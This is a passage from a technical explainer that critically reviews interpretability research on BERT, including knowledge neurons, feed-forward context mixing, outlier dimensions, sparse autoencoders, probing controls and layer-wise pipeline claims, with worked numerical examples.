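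Reading the top-activating texts is also a weak test by itself. Vijayakumar's survey *Analysis of Transformers* describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on single coordinates of BERT-base's final embeddings, rather than on feed-forward detectors. Annotators read the ten sentences that activated a coordinate most and looked for a shared property. The apparent patterns did not hold up when the experimenters tested the same coordinates on a different dataset, and they called this an interpretability illusion. A stronger test of a BERT detector's label is to write it from one corpus, use it to predict which texts in a second corpus will activate the detector, and count the correct predictions.

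### Searching for the neurons behind a fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for detectors in cased BERT-base that express particular facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They called these detectors knowledge neurons and found them as follows.

1. Write several fill-in prompts for the same fact in different words, such as "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]". Dai and colleagues used a collection of 27,738 facts with about nine prompts each.
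2. For each prompt, score every detector at the [MASK] token. Raise its activation from zero to its real value in 20 steps and add up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds. This is integrated gradients applied to a detector instead of an input.
3. Keep the detectors that score more than 20% of the highest score for that prompt.
4. Keep only those that pass for more than 70% of the prompts, which should filter out detectors that respond to the wording. Adjust the 70% in steps of five points until the facts of a relation have two to five neurons on average.

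This left 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts about different relations shared 0.09. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues ran the same filtering with raw activation as the score. Facts about different relations then shared 1.92 of about four neurons. This means that many of the neurons selected by the baseline are active whatever the prompt is about.

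The next step was to change the activations and rerun the model. The table gives the average relative change in the probability of the right answer.

| Change to the activations | Knowledge neurons | Detectors chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

A relative drop of 29% takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the right answer may well stay in first place.

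The suppression result is also partly built into the method. Adding up the response from zero to the real activation gives the total change in probability between those two points. A detector's score in step 2 therefore approximates, using 20 steps, the drop in probability from setting that detector alone to zero. The procedure selects the detectors with the largest drops, so a drop on the same prompts is expected. Doubling the activation is a fairer test because it goes outside the range used for selection.

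Dai and colleagues also collected new texts from a web search. The knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 in texts that mentioned both halves of a fact, with the answer masked, 0.019 in texts that mentioned only the first half, and −0.018 in random texts. The neurons evidently respond to something about the fact, even in texts that weren't used to choose them. But the control texts had random words masked, so a neuron that responds whenever a city fits the gap would produce the same contrast. Masking a city in the control texts would distinguish the two explanations.

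(Some published activations for single facts go as low as −0.59, which GELU cannot produce. Dai and colleagues probably recorded those before the GELU, and a replication should state where it measures.)

They then tried to edit facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from each neuron's $\mathbf{v}_i$ and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random detectors. Random detectors are a weak control because many of them hardly respond to the prompt, so editing them has little effect. A better control would be to edit detectors that are active on the prompt but unrelated to the fact.

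To erase a whole relation, they set the written vectors of its 20 most frequent neurons to zero. For place of birth, this raised BERT's perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so the starting value of 1,450 suggests that BERT had little knowledge of birthplaces to erase. Work location is a more convincing case because perplexity started at 58 and rose to 140, though perplexity on other relations also rose by 10.1%.

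### Do these neurons store knowledge?

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same search to grammar. Its main test on BERT uses sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The search found a detector for singular determiners in layer 11 and one for plural determiners in layer 10. The singular detector appeared in 93% of the determiner–noun pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and the plural detector appeared in every pair with "these" or "those".

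Setting the plural detector to zero lowered the probability of plural words, including words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually goes with plural nouns but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the detector reflects which words tend to occur together, and that such neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

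Their other objection is that the edits rarely change the outcome. BERT preferred the right determiner in 100% of the pairs before the edit and in 94.8% after it. On three similar sets of sentences, the figure fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which this kind of edit succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, but those tests used T5-XL and GPT-J, not BERT.

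These results rule out a fact or rule being stored in four detectors alone, but they don't show that the detectors are unimportant. The right form may start with a large lead, and other detectors or attention heads may supply the same information. A couple of detectors out of 36,864 have a considerable effect if they can flip 5% of the choices. It is fair to say that the layer-10 detector makes plural determiners more likely, but not that BERT stores plurality there.

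Whether such patterns count as knowledge is partly a matter of definition, but Niu and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on the definition, based on the idea that a system that knows a fact should also know it in reverse. They used a different editing method to make GPT-2 XL continue "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". The edited model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Edits to BERT's knowledge neurons should be tested in the same way.

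The neurons for grammar and for facts both lie mostly in the top layers, and Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that BERT handles grammar in lower layers than meaning. But the search scores neurons by their effect on the probability of the final word, so it finds where BERT turns information into a choice of word. It can't really test that view, because the information may have been in the vector for many layers by then.

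### How the block changes the mix of tokens

A feed-forward block can change how much each token influences a vector, even though it can't move information between tokens. After the attention block, the [MASK] vector is a sum of parts that came from "dog", "is" and the other tokens. If the detectors that fire respond mainly to the part from "dog", the feed-forward block's output depends mostly on "dog", even if that part was a short vector.

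Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extended the vector-length measure of context mixing to include this effect. They divide each detector's activation among the tokens with integrated gradients, starting from zero. For GELU the calculation reduces to a short rule. GELU multiplies its input $S$ by $\Phi(S)$, the cumulative normal distribution, which runs from 0 to 1. If $S$ is a sum of parts $S_u$, one for each token and one for the biases, then

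$$\text{contribution of } u \text{ to } n_i = S_u\,\Phi(S)$$

so every part gets the same multiplier. Suppose a detector receives 3 from "dog", 1 from "is" and −1 from the biases (invented numbers). The sum is 3, $\Phi(3)$ is almost 1, and the parts go through unchanged. If the biases supply −5 instead, the sum is −1, $\Phi(-1)$ is 0.16, and "dog" contributes only 0.48. Multiplying each token's contributions by the vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ and adding them up over all detectors gives one vector per token. The length of that vector is the token's entry in the new map.

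Kobayashi and colleagues computed these maps for the 992 Wikipedia passages from their 2020 study and measured the change at each step as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it. In BERT-base, the feed-forward step changed the map by 0.21 on average, most strongly in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. The normalisation after it changed the map by 0.27.

The block tends to strengthen links between tokens that belong together, such as pieces of one word or the words of a name or phrase. One of the researchers categorised the 50 most strengthened pairs in each layer by hand, so the categories are somewhat subjective. Frequent co-occurrence doesn't explain the effect, because its correlation with the strengthening was only 0.06 to 0.14.

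### What the residual connection and normalisation undo

Most of this change disappears before the next layer. In most layers, the residual connection adds back a vector more than twice as long as the block's output. Normalisation reverses more of the change, and the final map is much closer to the one from before the block. The feed-forward term can still have a large share because it also counts the output of earlier layers, which arrives through the residual connection.

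Normalisation can reverse the feed-forward block's change because the block's output has a few coordinates with very large values, and the learned gain tends to be small in those coordinates. In the BERT layers where the block had a large effect on the map, the correlation between a coordinate's gain and its average size in the feed-forward output was between −0.45 and −0.78. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of coordinates with the lowest gain, about eight of 768, the average feed-forward change fell from 0.21 to 0.09.

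They suspect that these coordinates flag a possible change in the mix, which normalisation then mostly erases, and that the layer does redundant work. The pattern could also come from measuring vector length, which depends on the squares of the coordinates, so eight very large ones can reorder the map while the other 760 hardly change. In that case, the apparent cancellation would mostly be the removal of a distortion in the measure. Rebuilding the maps from the other 760 coordinates at every step would show how much cancellation remains.

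The large values do affect the rest of the vector, because layer normalisation includes them in the standard deviation before the gain shrinks them. If 767 coordinates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last one is 40, the standard deviation of the whole vector is about 1.75. Dividing by that shrinks the other 767 to 57% of their size.

### Outlier dimensions, anisotropy and cosine similarity

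BERT's hidden states contain outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with unusually large values. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues reported in *BERT Busters* (2021) that disabling a very small number of them clearly worsened BERT's masked-word predictions and its results on other tasks, whereas BERT can often lose attention heads without harm. The outliers may still carry little information about the sentence. A coordinate with nearly the same large value everywhere carries almost none, but removing it could still hurt predictions because the later layers were trained with that value in place. Replacing each outlier with its average, instead of zero, would test whether BERT needs the information or only the constant offset.

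A single outlier coordinate can dominate cosine similarity. Two unrelated 768-dimensional vectors whose coordinates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 have a cosine of about 0. If one coordinate is set to 40 in both, the dot product becomes about 1,600 and each squared length about 2,367. The cosine rises to 0.68, which makes the unrelated tokens look similar. If the outlier's value instead varies between tokens, the cosine mostly compares that one coordinate.

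Anisotropy means that vectors crowd into one region of the space, so that even random pairs have a high cosine. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, cite a 2019 finding by Ethayarajh that anisotropy increases through the layers of transformers. In a simple model, every vector is a shared offset $m$ plus a part of its own with length $r$, and the individual parts are at right angles to one another and to $m$. The cosine of any pair is then

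$$\cos = \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + r^2}$$

which is 0.5 when the offset and the individual part are equally long. If the similarity of two words rises from 0.5 in layer 6 to 0.7 in layer 11, the offset may simply have grown. An outlier with a constant value is one source of such an offset, but an offset can also be spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates, so deleting the outliers may not be enough.

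To correct for both, collect hidden states from the layer over a large and varied sample of text, and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each coordinate across tokens. Then compare the standardised vectors

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

with the division done coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting $\mu$ removes the shared offset, and dividing by $\sigma$ stops a coordinate with a wide range from dominating. Each layer needs its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If the comparison is between words, leave [CLS] and [SEP] out of the sample. The average cosine of random token pairs should now be near zero, and it belongs in the write-up next to the result, both before and after the correction. One drawback is that coordinates that hardly vary now count as much as the rest, which can amplify noise. A version that only subtracts the mean shows whether the conclusion depends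 on this. And the correction applies only to the comparison, since BERT's next layer still receives the uncorrected vector.

The same offset may explain part of what Liu and colleagues found. They call a token a magnet if its cosine with the other tokens in a text predicts how long their vectors are. In BERT's early layers, function words such as "the" are strong "repelling" magnets, meaning that vectors closer to them in direction tend to be shorter. Liu and colleagues see no clear architectural reason for this, but BERT's normalisation provides one. Before the gain and bias are applied, every normalised vector has almost exactly the same length, $\sqrt{768}$ or about 27.7. Differences in length can therefore come only from how a vector's direction interacts with the gain and bias.

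A shared offset alone can produce repelling magnets. For example, the made-up vectors (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 4) share a first coordinate of 3. Their lengths are 3, 3.2 and 5, and their cosines with the first vector are 1, 0.95 and 0.6, so the longest vector points furthest from the first. Repeating the analysis after subtracting the mean to remove the offset would show how much of the pattern remains.

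Liu and colleagues also replaced the strong early magnets with zeros, and part-of-speech tagging accuracy dropped from 91% to below 10%. The drop is hard to attribute to magnetism, because the model had to tag some words whose own vectors were gone and because a zero vector is unlike BERT's normal hidden states.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single detector may respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a second model to find cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common form of the training objective:

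$$z = f(h), \qquad \hat h = b + Dz, \qquad \text{minimise } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, usually called features, and $z$ gives the amount of each. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps most of those amounts at or near zero. Unlike the 3,072 detectors in every layer, these features are not computed by BERT, so each one is a hypothesis about BERT that needs testing.

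Few studies apply sparse autoencoders to BERT itself. Many of the language-model experiments that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss use left-to-right models such as Gemma and Llama. The closest work is LangSAE, a method by Kim and colleagues that removes language identity from the embeddings of multilingual-e5, a BERT-style encoder, to improve search across languages. *SAE Encoder Embeddings*, a project page on Hugging Face, describes a plan to train ModernBERT and a sparse autoencoder together as a search model, but the project is still at the design stage and reports no results. Joint training would also change ModernBERT, so the resulting features wouldn't explain the released model.

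The survey describes a comparison by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders, in several settings, got similar interpretability scores whether the underlying model was trained or had randomised weights. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Anyone who trains an autoencoder on BERT should compare it with one trained on a BERT with random weights.

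The features may also be incomplete. In absorption, a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. A feature for countries might not activate on "Ireland" because a feature for Ireland already covers it, so an inactive feature doesn't mean that the information is missing. Simpler methods are often competitive. In one benchmark on controlling the output language of a Llama model, adding a direction computed from average hidden states scored 84.5, while the same approach with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the features may not be the only reason for the gap.

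Editing a feature brings a further problem, because $\hat h$ never matches $h$ exactly. If an investigator changes $z$ to $z'$ and feeds the reconstruction back into BERT, the prediction responds to the reconstruction error as well as to the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a version that keeps the error in place:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

With $z' = z$, the prediction should stay exactly the same, which makes a quick check on the code.

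## Testing what each layer encodes with probes

A probe tests whether a layer encodes a property chosen in advance, such as a word's part of speech, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns whichever units best reconstruct a hidden state. The probe is a small classifier trained on the layer's frozen vectors. If it can predict the property, the layer encodes that property in some form. Interpreting this result also requires knowing how much the classifier could have learned without BERT's help, and whether the layer computed the property or only preserved it from an earlier layer.

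### Training a probe on one layer

1. Run labelled text through BERT with dropout off and all parameters frozen. If BERT could change during training, it would rearrange its vectors to suit the task.
2. Save the hidden states of one layer. Where a label covers several tokens, average their vectors or combine them in some other fixed way.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the saved vectors.
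4. Score it on text that the classifier has not seen, and repeat for every layer with several random seeds.
5. Put the controls through the same steps and compare.

The simplest classifier is linear. With $z_t^l$ as the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, it computes

$$p(\text{label}) = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t^l A + c)$$

For 17 parts of speech, the matrix $A$ and the offsets $c$ have 768 × 17 + 17 = 13,073 numbers between them.

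*What Does BERT Learn About Prosody?* (Kakouros and O'Mahony, 2023) runs this kind of test on BERT-base with three collections of transcribed speech. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy in percent for some layers and for a classifier that reads a weighted average of all layers.

| Row in the paper | Radio news | Conversations | Audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| 2 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 89.5 |
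| 5 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 87.3 |
| 8 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 83.5 |
| 11 | 87.2 | 82.1 | 76.7 |
| Weighted average of layers | 96.0 | 97.9 | 98.5 |

Accuracy is at or near its peak in the first row and then falls. (The rows run from 0 to 11, so row 0 could be the embedding output or the first transformer layer.) Most words have one usual part of speech, which can be looked up from the word table alone, so the early peak doesn't show that BERT works out parts of speech in its first layers. The linear classifier is less accurate in the upper rows, but a different classifier might not be, so the fall doesn't mean that the information is gone.

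In the last row, audiobooks, the weighted average beats the best single layer by more than eight points. It is unclear why. The layers may hold complementary information, or the single-layer classifiers may not have finished learning. Plotting their training curves would help distinguish these explanations. An automatic tagger also produced the labels, so the probe learned to imitate that tagger, including its errors.

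Kakouros and O'Mahony mainly tested whether BERT's vectors can be used to predict which words a speaker will stress. They conclude that BERT uses surface, syntactic and semantic information, because the weights for this task are spread over many layers. On conversations, however, row 0 alone reaches 75.3% and the best row 76.1%, so a single-layer probe gains little from whatever the middle layers add about stress there.

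### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

The first control is to train the same classifier on layer 0. Those vectors contain no context, so only the gain over layer 0 can reflect what the transformer layers did. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. If the classifier scored 95% at layer 6, the gain from context would be six percentage points.

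It also helps to know what score a classifier would get by always choosing the most common label. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) trained probes to pick out the sentences needed to answer a question. On one dataset, the probes for the first five layers predicted the majority class every time and still got a decent score.

A BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing, can serve as a baseline for probing. A probe can still learn a fair amount from its hidden states, because they reflect the input words and attention mixes information from neighbouring words. Subtracting this probe's score from the score of a probe on the trained model shows how much pretraining added. Randomising only the twelve layers and keeping the trained word embeddings is a more specific test, because both models then start from the same information about each word.

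**Random labels.** Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be tag 7. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

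Suppose a large network scores 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70% (invented numbers). Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 5 points for the network and 25 for the linear probe. The network scores higher on real tags, but it could have got most of that score by memorising words, so the linear probe is better evidence that BERT's vectors are organised by part of speech.

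Selectivity can mislead when comparing layers. Random tags depend only on the word, and words are easiest to identify in the lower layers. Control accuracy may therefore fall with depth, which would raise selectivity even if the upper layers encode grammar no better than the lower ones.

**Description length.** Voita and Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it ends up doing. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with a uniform code over the $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost in bits is

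$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_j}\!\left(y_{t_j+1},\dots,y_{t_{j+1}} \mid z_{t_j+1},\dots,z_{t_{j+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the probe trained on the first $t_j$ examples and $S$ is the number of blocks.

With 1,000 labels and 16 possible tags, a uniform code takes 4 bits per label, or 4,000 bits. Suppose the first 100 labels take 400 bits. If a probe on layer 3 learns quickly and the other 900 labels take 0.5 bits each, the total is 850 bits. If a probe on layer 11 learns slowly and they take 1.5 bits each, the total is 1,750 bits. Both probes might reach 95% accuracy, so you wouldn't see this difference by comparing accuracies. A short description means the property is easy to extract, but it doesn't show that BERT extracts it.

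### Two scores for locating a property

Information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, so comparing the scores of single layers doesn't show where it becomes available. To avoid this problem, Tenney and colleagues gave their classifiers access to several layers at once and computed two scores.

For the first, the classifier reads a weighted sum of all the layers, and it learns the weights along with its other parameters:

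$$h_t = \gamma \sum_{l=0}^{L} s_l\, z_t^l, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a), \qquad \text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{l=0}^{L} l\, s_l$$

The second score comes from a series of separate classifiers. One sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. With $F_l$ as the F1 score when layers 0 to $l$ are available, the expected layer is

$$\Delta_l = F_l - F_{l-1}, \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}$$

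Here is an invented model with two transformer layers.

| Layer | Learned weight | F1 with layers up to this one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.60 | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.6. The expected layer is (1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.10) / 0.30 = 1.33. The two scores differ because layer 2 gets most of the weight, but layer 1 brings the larger gain.

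A centre of gravity can hide how spread out the weights are. In BERT-large, with layers 0 to 24, equal weights give a centre of 12, and so does putting all the weight on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from uniform. The weights also don't directly measure each layer's influence on the sum, because they multiply hidden states of different lengths. If one layer's vectors are twice as long as another's, they have the same influence at half the weight.

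The expected layer is skewed towards early layers because it counts each case at the first layer that makes it solvable, even if a later layer holds the same information more clearly. Negative gains can also distort the score. If the example had a third layer where F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.85 because the classifier overfits, the expected layer would become (0.20 + 0.20 − 0.15) / 0.25 = 1.0, although layers 1 and 2 hadn't changed. Tenney and colleagues saw such falls in the last one or two layers of BERT.

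### Does BERT follow a language pipeline?

Before neural networks took over, software usually analysed text in a fixed series of steps. It labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which expressions refer to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues tested whether BERT's layers follow that order. They used eight tasks:

- parts of speech
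- constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence
- dependencies, the grammatical links between words
- entity types, such as person or organisation
- semantic roles, such as agent or patient
- coreference, whether two expressions refer to the same thing
- proto-roles, finer properties of a participant in an event
- relations between two named things.

The classifier received only BERT's vectors for the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from those vectors.

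On BERT-large, both scores gave the order that Tenney and colleagues had expected: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in BERT-base, with the tasks at about the same depth relative to the top of the model.

The other three tasks fit less well. The classifiers resolved many entity examples at layer 1, with a long tail of examples resolved at later layers, although the paper's abstract places entity types between parsing and semantic roles. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to uniform and the gains came gradually across nearly all layers. Tenney and colleagues could not tell whether BERT represents such properties poorly or whether meaning is harder to localise than grammar.

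The two scores also point to different layers. For many tasks, the gains in F1 were highest in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, while the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since superficial statistics are enough to guess many cases. That makes sense, but the shortcuts also affect the ranking. If a task's test set contains more easy cases, its expected layer is lower, so BERT appears to handle the task earlier. Comparing tasks at matched difficulty would show how much of the order remains.

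Individual sentences often break this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" is a sports team. By layer 2 or 3, the classifiers in a poster by Tenney and colleagues labelled it as the thing being "smoked", and between layers 3 and 7 they changed its type from place to organisation. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "china today" is a television network. The label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and its entity type changed from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5. Agent became a possible label for its semantic role only in layers 6 to 9.

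Tenney and colleagues interpret the first example as BERT using the semantic role to correct the entity type. The order of the changes is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. A different classifier made the prediction at each depth, so a changed label may reflect a change in the classifier as well as in BERT. A direct test would be to alter the vectors that hold the role and check whether the entity type changes. Tenney and colleagues also chose these sentences because they were ambiguous, so the examples don't show how often BERT departs from the usual order.

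In 2019, Jawahar and colleagues ran a second group of probes and found surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both studies in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and found the evidence for this separation inconclusive. Their own probe, GridLoc, also takes into account token position, training round and random seed. They used it to find regularities stronger than those tied to depth, and concluded that layers alone may be the wrong way to explain how BERT is organised.

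That challenge undermines the habit of calling layer 4 "the syntax layer", though it doesn't refute the average order. The order describes where a particular kind of classifier can easily read a property, and the two scores give different layers, so assigning each layer a job requires more evidence.

### Properties that an earlier layer formed

A probe can still find a property many layers after a block added it, because the residual connections carry the property upwards unless later blocks cancel it. A probe's success at layer 12 therefore doesn't show that layer 12 contributed anything.

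Finding what one layer contributes requires comparing it with the layer below. An investigator can give the probe both layers, as the cumulative classifiers do, and measure the gain over the lower layer alone. Even a clear gain has several possible causes. Attention may have brought the property over from another token that already held it, or the feed-forward block may have rewritten information already in the vector so that a linear probe can now read it.

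In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced probe scores back through Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, two left-to-right models larger than BERT. They replaced the feed-forward blocks with a sparse model whose features are easier to follow, then identified which features raised a probe's score on a given prompt. The probes tested for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Some features varied across prompts and layers, but a shared core appeared early and persisted through the network. A probe that performs best at layer 22 may therefore depend on features from much earlier layers.

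They also compared the features behind a probe's score with the features behind the next token. In Gemma, the probe's toxicity score at layer 22 was 102.5. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe lowered the score to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that mattered only to the token changed the token every time but moved the score by only 0.7. So a model can encode a property that hardly affects its current output.

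The split partly results from the method, because Palit and colleagues chose the probe-only features by excluding everything their tracing linked to the next token. The split was also less clear for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features changed Gemma's next token in 25% of cases, and it barely changed Llama's truthfulness score. These experiments did not test BERT, but the warning applies to any model with residual connections. To find out whether BERT uses a probed property, an investigator has to erase it and rerun the model.

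A probe on a whole sentence raises a further question, because the property may sit in only a few of its tokens. Two years before Value Zeroing, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained probes on the average of a sentence's token vectors, $h_{\text{avg}}$, leaving out [CLS]. They then scored each token $i$ by

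$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{\text{avg}}} \cdot h_i$$

where $y$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A probe for sentence length was right 91% of the time at the first layer and 44% at the last. In the higher layers, it relied mainly on [SEP] and full stops, whose vectors still showed how far into the sentence they stood. Most other frequent words had lost that information.

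The token scores also showed that when Mohebbi and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words, a probe for scrambled sentences relied mostly on the vectors of the swapped words. The word piece "##s" mattered for both noun number and verb tense, since it ends words like "books" and "reads" when the tokenizer splits them. After the first layers, its vectors formed a separate cluster for each use. A statement like "layer 9 encodes sentence length" can therefore be true of almost no token except [SEP].

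### Phases in question answering

The pipeline studies used pretrained BERT, whereas van Aken and colleagues looked at models fine-tuned to answer questions and described four phases. They used SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several places; and bAbI, a set of artificial reasoning puzzles. For each example, they reduced a layer's token vectors to two dimensions and plotted them.

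In one puzzle, the question is what Emily is afraid of. The text includes the facts that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats, along with facts about sheep and mice.

1. In the early layers, tokens cluster by topic. In a SQuAD example about school punishments, school words form one group and countries another.
2. In the middle layers, tokens cluster by their relations in this particular text. "Emily" moves close to "wolf" and "wolves".
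3. The tokens of the question then move close to the facts that answer it. Here that is "wolves are afraid of cats".
4. In the last layers, most clusters dissolve and the answer, "cats", stands apart from the other tokens.

Two-layer probes trained separately on each layer gave a similar sequence. They could identify entity types first, while their performance on coreference and relations peaked later. They were best at telling relevant sentences from irrelevant ones in the last layers. The tasks overlapped heavily, and van Aken and colleagues note that several phases can run at once.

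The plots are less convincing than the probes. Van Aken and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the vectors to two dimensions and kept the one that showed the most distinct clusters. To check that these clusters were real, they ran a clustering algorithm on the full vectors, but they set the number of clusters to match the plots. This check could have failed, but it isn't independent of the plots. A stronger test would state a prediction in advance, for example that question tokens are closer to the relevant sentence than to the others, and measure how often it holds across the test set.

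The last phase, in which the answer separates from the other tokens, is almost unavoidable for a model with an answer-span head. The head scores each token from its own final vector, so it can pick out the answer only if the answer's vector differs from the others. Clear separation doesn't seem necessary in general, since GPT-2 scored 99.9 on the bAbI tasks even though the vector for the answer "cats" stayed close to the rest of its sentence in the last layer.

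The plots may be most useful for studying errors. In one SQuAD example, van Aken and colleagues attribute the wrong answer "lectures" to the model matching the question to the wrong sentence in an earlier layer. When the model had little confidence, the phases often didn't appear and the tokens stayed in a single cluster. The four phases don't show that an answer is correct, because a confident wrong answer produces them too, centred on the wrong words.

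### Magnet tokens, a method without a probe

Penn, one of the three researchers who challenged the pipeline in 2022, also worked on a study that tries to recover it without training a classifier. Liu and colleagues argue that their magnet tokens avoid the main objection to probing because they let researchers examine BERT's vectors directly.

A magnet's strength measures how well a token's cosines predict the lengths of the vectors in a text. It is the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit, with the sign of the slope, so a strength of −0.8 marks a repelling magnet whose cosines account for 80% of the variance in length. The measurements cover 100 English paragraphs of about 200 words each, in BERT and four left-to-right models.

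Liu and colleagues then correlated magnet strength at each layer with word class, coding content words such as nouns and verbs as 1 and function words such as "the" as 0. The correlation was as high as 0.8 in the early layers, meaning that function words were mostly repelling magnets there, and it fell with depth. They take this as a sign that early layers handle syntax.

The offset that BERT's vectors share can by itself produce repelling magnets, and so can function words whose vectors are short and point in similar directions. The calculation also includes the token's cosine with itself, which is 1. If the other 200 cosines scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the token's own point supplies about a third of the total spread. If the token's vector is short, that point pulls the line towards a negative slope, and other copies of the same word pull it further. Leaving out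 the token and its copies would be an easy check.

A method without a probe still needs a layer-0 baseline. Whether a word is a function word or a content word depends largely on the word's identity, which the word embedding table already supplies. The correlation shows that the early layers' geometry reflects this distinction, but not that those layers compute the sentence's grammatical structure.

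Liu and colleagues also tested whether BERT needs the magnets. They fine-tuned one copy for part-of-speech tagging and another for sentiment, and zeroed the vectors of strong magnets (those with $R^2$ above 0.5) at a single layer. They zeroed repelling magnets in the early layers and attracting ones in the late layers. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of random tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

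| Layer | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 76.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 12 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 92.9 | 90.2 |

The division between early layers needed for syntax and late layers needed for meaning is much less clear than it looks, for several reasons.

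The paper seems to have swapped the unmodified accuracies, which it gives as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment. If those figures were right, removing tokens at layers 10 and 11 would have raised the tagger's accuracy to exactly 94.9% in all four cases. If 94.9% is instead the tagger's unmodified score, these ablations didn't change its accuracy, and 91.5% fits the sentiment results well. The tagger's accuracy may have stayed the same because the model had few or no strong attracting magnets at those layers. In that case, the ablations removed hardly any tokens, and the results can't show that late magnets are unimportant for syntax.

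The random control also zeroes vectors that the tagger has to label, so it partly accounts for the effect of losing them, but the two sets of tokens differ in word class as well as in how strongly they act as magnets. A fairer control would zero function words that aren't strong magnets. Scoring only the words whose vectors weren't zeroed would be better still.

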